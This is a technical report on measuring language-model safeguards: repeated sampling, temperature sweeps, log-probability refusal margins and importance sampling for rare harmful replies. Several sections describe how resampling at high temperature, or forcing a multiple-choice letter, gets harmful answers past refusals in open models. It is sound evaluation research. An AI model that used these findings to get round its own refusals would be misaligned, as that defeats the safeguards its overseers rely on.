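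Putting an average rate into the simple formula therefore overstates how many requests will fail. Feng and colleagues instead make 100 attempts per request, fit the curve and extend it to 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a naive baseline. They caution that the fitted values apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so an evaluator has to refit the curve whenever one of these changes.

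Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a comparison. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Evaluators comparing two attacks or two models should give both the same number of attempts and report results at more than one value of $k$.

### What the studies found

By 2024, researchers had shown that changing the decoding settings was enough to weaken refusals in open models. Newer studies have mostly found the same effect, but its size varies widely between models.

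The share of unsafe answers from OLMo-3-7B, the Allen Institute's small open model, hardly changed at ordinary temperatures. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports tests of an instruction-tuned version at a range of temperatures, with top-p at 0.9. Up to a temperature of 1, the share stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% on one set of harmful requests and between 5.2% and 6.4% on another. Two runs of the same model at identical greedy settings differed by 0.9 percentage points on the first set, so most of the variation below a temperature of 1 could be chance. At 1.3 the shares rose to 8.3% and 14.1%. At 1.6 they remained high, but on the first set the measure of whether the model had done what the request asked fell to zero, a sign of garbled text.

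Other models react at lower temperatures. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested reasoning models given a new form of safety training. Attacks succeeded more often as the temperature rose, with a sharp increase above 0.8 on the harder of two benchmarks, while top-p and top-k had milder effects. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), models based on Llama always gave more harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but models based on Mistral showed no clear difference. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) also found large differences between models and recommends a temperature sweep as a diagnostic. That seems right, since an evaluator can't assume that temperature will affect two models in the same way.

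An average can hide how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures from 0 to 1 with five random seeds each. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. With the temperature held at 1, the range was 13% to 24%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so the overall figure shouldn't be used to estimate instability for requests about weapons or hacking.

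Larsen recommends one reply per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling across temperatures. These numbers are suitable for learning how a model usually responds to a prompt, but far too small for finding rare failures. A failure that occurs in 1% of replies has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of ten.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested repeated sampling at a high temperature on seven open models, including recent Qwen and Gemma models. For each model, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and drew ten replies to each at a temperature of 2, with cut-offs meant to keep the text coherent. On average, 91.9% of the replies were still coherent refusals, but between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent non-refusal. If the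 other 8.1% of replies had been coherent non-refusals spread evenly over the prompts, the simple formula would predict about 57% of prompts. The observed figures are lower partly because some prompts produce non-refusals much more often than others, as in Feng and colleagues' model, and partly because some of the 8.1% were gibberish. Not all the non-refusals were harmful, since about half of the prompts in the full set were ones a model ought to answer.

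Howard and colleagues also built a defence that first checks how the model would reply under greedy decoding. If that reply is a refusal, the user gets it. Otherwise, the software samples normally at the high temperature. This kept 98.3% of refusals. An evaluator should ask whether the developer uses such a check, because a temperature sweep through the product will then show little change in refusals even if the weights are sensitive to temperature.

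In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests, with no attack added, to Llama 2-7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. In their main benchmark, the model had not complied with any of the 50. After 100 attempts, a judge model counted at least one success for half of the requests, and a cruder method, which looks for the absence of refusal phrases, counted at least one for every request. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The disagreement between the two scoring methods is more useful. Scoring errors accumulate over attempts in the same way as real failures do. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of refusals will report a success for 63% of requests after 100 attempts, even if the model never complies. Someone should read the replies counted as successes before anyone relies on the total.

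Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Customers can't repeat the sweeps on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so evaluators have good reason to request sampling controls for the largest models.

### Why identical settings give different replies

Neither a temperature of 0 nor a fixed seed guarantees the same text. The two greedy runs of OLMo-3-7B gave identical replies to only 63% of the requests in one set and 55% in the other. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of prompts changed label at a temperature of 0, though the judge caused some of those changes.

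This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network's logits come from very long sums. If the two highest logits are almost equal, a difference this small can change which token ranks first, and every later token then depends on the new one.

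Rounding errors would be the same in every run if the additions always happened in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports a 2025 explanation from Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab for why they vary. A service processes many users' requests together in batches, and the software may split up the sums differently when the batch size changes, so a reply can depend on how busy the service is. Hardware also affects results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared results across 12 hardware and software configurations, and notes that users often can't control these.

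The same shifts can alter results at higher temperatures because they change the token probabilities themselves, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out. Developers can prevent these shifts, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repetition as a tractable engineering problem, although existing fixes slow the service down. Commercial services generally promise less. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the service makes only a "best effort" to return the same response for a fixed seed.

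An evaluator should treat a run at temperature 0 as one sample. Repeating the whole test two or three times shows how much the score varies between identical runs. Any difference between models or settings smaller than this variation needs more data.

### Noticing a changed model or a hidden setting

Models sometimes run with different settings from those the evaluator requested. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, warns that it silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5, and the request still succeeds. Agno, a software library, used to drop an explicit temperature of 0 for Claude models, so they ran at a default of about 1.

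Defaults also differ between models. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high reasoning effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so the same request gets a different amount of thinking from each unless the evaluator sets the effort. The model behind a name can also change. In October 2026 OpenAI moved the name "chat-latest" to a newer model, so a test that used that name before and after the change would have mixed two models.

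If log-probabilities are available, the evaluator can use them to check whether the model has changed, using few tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes sending the same short prompt repeatedly and comparing the log-probabilities for a single output token. Fine-tuning or compressing a model typically changes all its weights, so even one token can reveal the change. Batching also shifts these values slightly, so the evaluator needs a set of readings from the first day to know how much variation is normal.

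Log-probabilities can also show that the actual sampling temperature differs from the stated one. In the first section's example, "Sure" had a probability of 11% at a temperature of 1 and 23% at 2. If the service reports 11% but 23% of several hundred replies open with "Sure", it is sampling at a temperature of about 2. Before making this comparison, the evaluator has to find out whether the service calculates its log-probabilities before or after applying the temperature.

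An evaluator who gets only text can check for changes during the test by sending one prompt that has several plausible answers 100 times at the start and 100 times at the end. If the most common answer goes from 30 replies to 50, the change is nearly three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The evaluator then has grounds to ask the developer what changed, since the check can't show whether it was the model, the system prompt or a setting.

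### What to record

| Record | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, the service that ran it, dates and times, and which model answered if the system can switch |
| Prompt | Full text, system prompt, tools and earlier turns |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k, any other cut-off or repetition penalty, seeds, and maximum length |
| Reasoning | Effort level, and whether the maximum length includes reasoning |
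| Source of each setting | Chosen by the evaluator, left at a default, or unavailable |
| Attempts | Number per request, when attempts stopped, and how the evaluator combined them |
| Scoring | Judge model and version, its instructions, and the threshold for success |
| Computing | Hardware, software versions and numerical precision, where known |
| Results | Every raw reply, with log-probabilities if available |

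*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) compares 14 models, using a temperature of 0 where the researchers could set it and the provider's default elsewhere. Mixing settings this way is often unavoidable, but some of the difference between two models may come from their settings.

Nguyen and colleagues report their sampling settings in unusual detail, including the repetition penalty and the number of tokens it covers. But they list a seed of 0 and state that the 100 repeats kept the benchmark's other settings. If the seed had stayed at 0, the replies should have been nearly identical, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess how the seeds changed.

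Even with a complete record, the released version may differ from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before its release. An evaluator who tested an early version should keep a fixed subset of prompts and rerun it on the released version with the same settings and number of attempts.

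## Getting more precise scores from log-probabilities

A model's test score depends partly on which questions the evaluator picked and which answers the model happened to sample. Log-probabilities can remove the randomness from sampling answers. On a multiple-choice test, this can increase precision as much as tripling the number of questions would.

### Two sources of noise in a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from all the questions the evaluator could have asked, since the aim is to measure a skill and not performance on one particular list. The score on question $i$ is then

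$$s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the average score the model would get on that question over endless attempts, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the luck of a single attempt. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of a score averaged over $n$ questions splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variation in difficulty between questions, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is the average randomness in the answers. Adding questions reduces the effect of both. Drawing $K$ answers to each question and averaging them divides only the second term by $K$.

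In Miller's worked example, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. An even spread from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12. On a question the model gets right with probability $x$, the answers have a variance of $x(1-x)$, which averages 1/6 over the range. With one answer per question, randomness in the answers therefore makes up two-thirds of the total of 1/4. With $K$ answers, the variance of the score is

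$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{6K}\right)$$

Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

If the model answers with a single letter, the evaluator can use log-probabilities to get the average score of endless attempts without repeated sampling. Suppose the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.7. The evaluator records 0.7 as the score for the question, whereas a single sample would have scored 1 or 0. This removes the variation between attempts, so only the variation between questions is left.

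In the example, a test with 500 questions and one answer to each has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2.2 percentage points. Other methods reach the same precision with fewer questions:

| Method | Variance compared with one answer | Questions needed | Answers drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 100% | 500 | 500 |
| Two answers | 67% | 334 | 668 |
| Four answers | 50% | 250 | 1,000 |
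| Ten answers | 40% | 200 | 2,000 |
| Probability of the correct letter | 33% | 167 | None |

Reading probabilities reduces the number of questions needed by 333. That is a large reduction if specialists have to write each question and check that its answer is hard to look up. Resampling also reduces the number of questions needed, but the evaluator has to sample more answers.

Evaluators who resample should average the answers to each question before they calculate the standard error. If they treated four answers to each of 250 questions as 1,000 independent results, they would report a standard error of 1.6 points when the correct figure is 2.2. Treating related questions as independent causes a similar problem, which log-probabilities don't fix. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated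 as if the questions were independent.

### The gain on real tests

Difficulty is spread unevenly in real tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that a U-shaped curve fits many of them well, with a lot of questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Under that curve, randomness in the answers accounts for half of a single score's variance, so reading probabilities would reduce the number of questions needed from 500 to 250, compared with 167 in Miller's example.

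Comparisons between two models benefit more. If both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between questions cancels out and randomness in the answers becomes the main source of noise. In Wang's comparisons on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of that due to the answers, so the answers typically accounted for more than 80% of the variance.

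Miller's formula for sample sizes can be used to estimate how many fewer questions a test needs when the evaluator has probabilities. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Suppose also that difficulty is evenly spread and the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5. The test needs about 3,630 questions if each model answers each question once, but only about 730 if the evaluator uses each model's probability of answering correctly. (Miller gives 969 for the second case, but he uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models, and his own formula gives 1/12.) The same calculation applies to a model before and after fine-tuning, because the two versions can answer the same questions.

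All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the proportions may differ for refusals. Many of the gains also came from averaging repeated answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. HumanEval answers are whole programs, so no single token's probability shows whether one works.

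### Why temperature 0 is no substitute

Miller advises against removing randomness by setting the temperature to 0, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

He uses a true/false test in which the model's chance of being right at a temperature of 1 again ranges evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives the more probable answer, so it is certain to be right on questions where its chance was above one-half and certain to be wrong where it was below. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question was already 1/4, so the evaluator has gained no precision and has moved all the noise into the part that resampling can't reduce.

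Temperature 0 can also bias the score. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 varies evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1. Its true average at that temperature is 2/3, but its score at temperature 0 is 3/4, because three-quarters of those chances are above 1/2. The variance between questions also rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

Wang measured the same shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise came from the answers, and at 0.2 most of it came from the questions, while the total stayed about the same.

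### What the service has to show

A developer can grant "log-probabilities" in several forms, and only some of them support these methods.

| What the evaluator sees | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the sampled tokens | Scoring the text the model happened to write | The probability of the correct answer when the model wrote a different one |
| Log-probabilities of the top few tokens at each position | Scoring a multiple-choice answer | Tokens too unlikely to make the list |
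| Log-probabilities of any text the evaluator supplies | Scoring a chosen answer, refusal or harmful reply that the model may never write by itself | Other wordings with the same meaning |
| Logits for every possible next token | All of the above, one token at a time, at any temperature | Nothing at that position |

Charnock and colleagues' list of grey-box tools defines log-probabilities as those "of output tokens" and includes logits separately. A developer who follows that wording might share log-probabilities only for the tokens the model sampled. If the model answers "C" with a probability of 0.6 and the right answer is "B", the evaluator learns only that the probability of "B" is at most 0.4. Miller's method needs the exact probability of "B", so evaluators should request log-probabilities for the top few tokens or, better, for text they supply.

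A list of the top few tokens is usually enough for a test of ability. If the correct letter is missing and the last token on the list has a probability of 0.002, the letter's probability can't be higher than that, and treating it as 0 hardly changes the score. In a test of safeguards, the evaluator may need to tell a one-in-1,000 chance of a harmful reply from a one-in-a-million chance, so a missing probability can be a serious problem.

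The evaluator also needs to read the probability at the right point in the response. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the answer letter that had the highest first-token probability to the answer the model went on to write. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the two disagreed on 51% of questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. Accuracy was 35% when scored by first token and 41% when scored by written answer. On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch reached 66%, and refusals were a major cause.

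Those models are old, but the same mistake can still ruin a score. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a science test on which five models averaged between 71% and 90%. When the prompt asked for reasoning first but the scoring software still read the first character, measured accuracy fell to between 10% and 20% because the replies began with words such as "Let" or "First". Extracting the answer from the right place recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

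Even when evaluators read the probabilities at the right token position, they can calculate the score in two ways. Suppose the correct letter has a probability of 0.45, the three other letters share 0.25, and the remaining 0.30 is on tokens that aren't letters. The raw score is 0.45, which counts every other opening as a failure. Dividing by the four letters' total of 0.70 gives 0.64, which estimates how often the model would choose the correct letter if it had to pick one. Evaluators should report which score they use.

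### When the model reasons before it answers

The full gain requires a token or short text whose probability the evaluator can read straight after the question. Current models usually write out long reasoning first, and the answer depends on how that reasoning goes. The probability of a correct answer $y^*$ to a question $x$ is then an average over every piece of reasoning $z$ the model could write:

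$$p(\text{correct}) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\,p(y^* \mid x, z)\,\right]$$

An evaluator can't sum over every possible chain of reasoning, but can sample some chains, read the probability of the correct answer at the end of each, and average the results. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this probability as a reward for training models. If only one string counts as correct, the average has the same expected value as the score from marking sampled answers, but less variance because it removes the randomness of sampling the final answer.

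How much this helps depends on how random the answer still is once the model has written its reasoning. Suppose half of the sampled chains of reasoning lead to the correct answer with a probability of 0.8 and the other half with a probability of 0.2. Using that probability as the score, instead of marking one sampled answer right or wrong, removes 64% of the variance. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it removes only 4%, because the reasoning already almost determines the answer.

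The evidence suggests reasoning models are usually closer to the second case. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, confidence on mathematics problems mostly stayed near its starting or final level. The largest jump from one sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They kept only the cases in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, so the pattern may be weaker across all questions.

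A model can also be highly confident in a wrong answer after reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that the more often a model's reasoning mentioned an answer, the more confident the model tended to become in it, even when it was wrong. When the researchers had a model reason and answer again with its earlier answer still in view, its confidence rose to near certainty after one round. An evaluator who sees a probability of 0.99 after one piece of reasoning therefore knows little about how often the model would get the question right.

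For a reasoning model, most of the remaining luck is in which line of reasoning it takes, and the evaluator needs several complete attempts at each question to average it out. Some methods make those attempts go further:

- Comparing two models question by question costs nothing extra and works without any log-probabilities.
- Stopping the reasoning early saves tokens that can pay for more attempts. Scalena and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to detect when it had settled on an answer, and saved up to 55% of the reasoning with little loss of accuracy. This needs deeper access than log-probabilities, and the evaluator should check that it doesn't change the score.
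- *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) reduces variance in mathematics tests with comparative signals. The ten models it covers include closed ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Another method, from *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), uses the probabilities along the whole reply. It starts from a running estimate of the final score, updated at each token. It then replaces the change caused by the token the model drew with the average change over all the tokens it could have drawn. This removes some of the random variation from sampling without changing the expected result.

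The method greatly reduced the computing needed to count how often particular phrases appear in text from GPT-2. For half of the phrases that could be measured reliably, it needed 1.2% or less of the computing that ordinary sampling would take. But for the readability of a whole story, several versions of the method cut the variance by only 8% to 13% compared with an existing method. Most capability tests resemble the readability case, because success depends on the whole answer. The method also needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Both experiments used very small models.

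Supplying the correct answer and reading its probability has some practical problems. The same characters can form different tokens depending on what comes before them, so an answer pasted in at the wrong point may get a misleadingly low probability. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the reasoning one character before the end of the tag that introduces the answer. A question may also have several correct strings, such as "8/5" and "1.6", and supplying only one would understate the model's ability. If there are many acceptable answers, sampling answers and marking them is usually safer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) found that long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, so raw probabilities are a poor way to compare questions whose answers differ in length.

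### How close a refusing model is to complying

Suppose two versions of a model each refuse a harmful request 20 times out of 20, but on average one complies once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in 100. Even the less safe version has an 82% chance of refusing all 20 times. If the evaluator can read the probability of a refusal directly, one query to each version can show the difference between 0.9999 and 0.99.

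These numbers look alike as percentages, so it helps to use the gap between two log-probabilities:

$$\text{margin} = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{compliance} \mid x)$$

The margin is 9.2 for the stronger version and 4.6 for the weaker one. It would be 0 for a model equally likely to refuse or comply. An evaluator can use the margin to find the requests on which a model is closest to complying, or to detect refusals weakening between versions before any sampled reply changes.

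The hard part is deciding which text to treat as a sign of refusal. In some models, the first token alone is informative. *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and testing chatbots, found that Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26.

The token "I" can begin either a refusal or "I'd be happy to help". Of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B that Howard and colleagues examined, 87 opened with "I'm sorry, but I". In the cases they traced token by token, "sorry" was the third token, and the word that made the refusal explicit, such as "cannot", was the seventh. The first token would barely separate those refusals from a friendly answer. A reply can also apologise and then help. If the model reasons before replying, the evaluator has to sample the reasoning and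 then measure the refusal.

Even a first token designed to signal whether a model will refuse is not fully reliable. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains models to begin each reply with a special token that marks it as a refusal or a response. This token makes the matching kind of reply very likely but not certain, so the researchers still had a judge model read the replies.

A longer phrase is more specific but may miss refusals with different wording. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" to measure refusal in Llama-3.2-3B. In a simple model fitted to these values, the cut-off that best separated refusals from other replies was about −28, a probability below one in a trillion. Yet Llama refused 63% of the harmful prompts, so these values can't be the chance that it will refuse, though they might help to rank prompts.

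*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of a list of refusals. The total covers more wordings but still omits any that aren't on the list. If one entry is the beginning of another, the evaluator should drop the longer one, since the shorter one's probability already includes it.

Evaluators can also use supplied text to find out what kind of refusal a model has learned, which the refusal rate may not reveal. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) compares trained models with their original versions on four sets of text: the model's own favourite refusals, other models' favourites, 24 generic refusals, and harmful answers. For each text, it averages the log-probabilities of up to the first 16 tokens, so that long texts don't score lower because of their length. If all three sets of refusals become more likely, the model has learned to refuse, but if only its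 own favourites do, it has learned to repeat one sentence.

The format of the request matters as much as the choice of text. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also asked the questions without the answer options and drew eight or ten replies to each. In multiple-choice form, the models almost never refused, even on questions they refused most of the time in open form, and they answered those about as accurately as the ones they never refused. The instruction to reply with a letter was what suppressed the refusals. Letter probabilities are therefore useful for measuring what a model knows, since refusals rarely get in the way, but they reveal almost nothing about its safeguards.

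The evaluator should check each of these measures against full replies before relying on it. One way is to choose about 50 requests with margins from low to high, sample 20 replies to each at the product's settings, and see whether compliance falls as the margin rises. If it doesn't, the chosen text is a poor stand-in for refusal in that model. The check should use the model without its classifiers, so that blocked replies don't count as refusals.

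## Estimating how often a rare harmful reply occurs

The log-probability of a refusal phrase can help rank requests by risk, but it can't show how often a model gives a harmful answer, because harmful answers take too many forms to list. An evaluator can measure that rate directly by sampling replies and having a judge label them. If harmful replies are very rare, this takes more samples than most evaluators can collect. Importance sampling needs far fewer, because the evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

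If a model's failure rate is 1 in 10,000, every prompt might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, or one prompt in 10,000 might get one every time. The number of incidents would be about the same, but repeatedly sampling replies to an ordinary prompt would never reveal the second problem. Evaluators therefore need different methods for rare harmful replies to a given prompt and for rare prompts that reliably produce them.

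### Why plain sampling fails

Suppose a model's true rate of harmful replies to one prompt is 1 in 10,000. The chance that 500 samples contain no harmful reply is $0.9999^{500}$, or about 95%. In the other 5% of cases, the evaluator usually sees exactly one and estimates the rate at 1 in 500, which is 20 times too high.

With a true rate of $\mu$ and $n$ samples, the standard error of the estimate, as a share of the rate itself, is

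$$\frac{1}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\mu}}$$

The expected number of harmful replies is $n\mu$, and estimating the rate to 10% precision takes about 100 harmful replies, or a million samples at a rate of 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 replies with no harmful ones would be enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but not to estimate it. For a rate of one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that 10% precision takes about 100 billion samples.

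Rare harmful replies occur in models that seem safe in ordinary tests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five open models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own judge model. They added no attack to the requests, and compared one greedy reply to each request with 10,000 replies sampled at a temperature of 1.

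| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge's errors, which also add up over 10,000 replies.

### Importance sampling step by step

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the real model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 if not. The rate is the total probability of all harmful replies:

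$$\mu = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,h(y)$$

Now let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability of the same reply under the altered model. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q$ changes nothing:

$$\mu = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y)$$

This is an average over replies from the altered model, so the evaluator can estimate it by sampling $n$ replies from that model. Each harmful reply counts as its weight, $w_i = p(y_i \mid x)/q(y_i \mid x)$, and each harmless one counts as zero:

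$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,h(y_i)$$

The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model has some chance of producing every harmful reply that the real one can produce. The evaluator should therefore sample from the altered model without top-p or top-k cut-offs, which would make some replies impossible.

Evaluators compute the weight by subtracting log-probabilities and exponentiating the difference. If a reply has a log-probability of −150.0 under the real model and −142.4 under the altered one, its weight is $e^{-7.6}$, or about 0.0005, because the altered model is about 2,000 times as likely to write it.

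Suppose an evaluator draws 500 replies from the altered model, 20% of them are harmful, and those 100 have an average weight of 0.0005. The estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{100 \times 0.0005}{500} = 0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000. If the weights are all equal, the only uncertainty is in how many of the 500 replies turn out harmful, and the standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million replies to match that.

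Mistakes by the judge distort the estimate more here than in plain sampling. Weights average 1 over everything the altered model could write, so if the harmful fifth of replies has an average weight of 0.0005, the harmless replies must average about 1.25. One refusal wrongly labelled harmful would add about 1.25/500, or 0.0025, and make the estimate 26 times too high. Someone should therefore read the supposedly harmful replies with the largest weights. The average weight of all 500 replies is also worth checking. If it is far from 1, the two models may have scored the text under different settings, or the altered model may rarely write what the real one usually does.

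### Effective sample size and long replies

The figure of 9% assumed equal weights. Effective sample size measures how far the weights depart from that, by giving the number of equally weighted replies that would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 100 harmful replies of equal weight, the effective sample size is 100. But suppose 99 of them have a weight of 0.0001 and one has a weight of 0.0401. The average weight is still 0.0005 and the estimate is still 1 in 10,000, but the effective sample size is only 1.6 because one reply supplies 80% of the total weight.

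If the evaluator had drawn another reply of weight 0.0001 instead of that one, all the weights would have been equal. The effective sample size would have been 100, the maximum, and the estimate 1 in 50,000, five times too low. A low effective sample size is therefore a warning, but a high one doesn't rule out that the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful reply that the real model favours. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own use of the measure.

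They also split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mu^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the share of the altered model's replies that are harmful, and $\chi^2$ is the variance of the harmful replies' weights divided by the square of their mean. In the example, $r$ is 0.2 and $\chi^2$ is 0, so the error is 9%. If $\chi^2$ were 3, the error would be about 19%. Altering the model more strongly raises $r$ but also tends to spread out the weights, so the model that gives harmful replies most often is rarely the best one to sample from. The ideal altered model would make every harmful reply more likely by the same factor.

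Long replies make this harder because a reply's weight is the product of one ratio for each token. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 10% per token. Over $L$ tokens, the variance of the log-weight is $0.01L$, and if log-weights follow a bell curve, the effective share of the sample is $e^{-0.01L}$. This share is 37% for replies of 100 tokens, 2% for 400 and below 0.01% for 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, the estimate would depend almost entirely on one or two replies.

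Angell and colleagues used two remedies. The first was to sample only the first few tokens from the altered model and let the real model write the rest, which makes every later ratio exactly 1. With a switch after 20 tokens, the effective share in the example would be 82% for a reply of any length. However, the real model may return to refusing after the switch, which lowers $r$. The second was to mix the two models' probabilities at each token, so that any reply the real model can give remains possible.

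### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same five models and 313 requests. They altered the models by changing activations, which requires white-box access, and used a tenth of the requests to choose settings that kept the variance low. They then used one altered version of each model for all requests. Estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. In their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough for rates around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, which they tested on two models with 20 harmless but leading questions for each behavior. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

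These comparisons can't verify the rarest estimates. With 10,000 plain samples, the lowest observable rate above zero is 1 in 10,000, from a single harmful reply. Even with ten harmful replies, the 95% interval is about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful replies, so their much smaller estimates, some below one in a billion, were not checked this way.

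Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probability they could calculate, which let them test the method on probabilities as low as one in a billion. For each event, they trained an altered copy of the model, rewarding it for making the event more likely and penalising it for departing from the original model. Most of the 319 events were the appearance of a chosen word in a short continuation, so they resemble harmful replies only in being rare. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the table gives the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability.

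| Model | Reply length | Importance sampling | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million |
| GPT-2 Small | 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million |
| Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) | 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million |

After training, 128 samples were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability for GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million. That error is large for most purposes, but small enough to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a million.

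Training the altered copy took 38,400 replies per event in the main tests. Even including this training, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling on the GPT-2 events in the table. But for one event that required three words in order and had a probability of about 1 in 10,000, it used more than twice as much computing as plain sampling. Training a copy is therefore worthwhile only for very rare events, or if one copy can serve many requests, as in Angell and colleagues' tests. The gains were also smaller on Gemma-2 and when the event required several words, which suggests that larger models and more complicated harms may be harder to handle.

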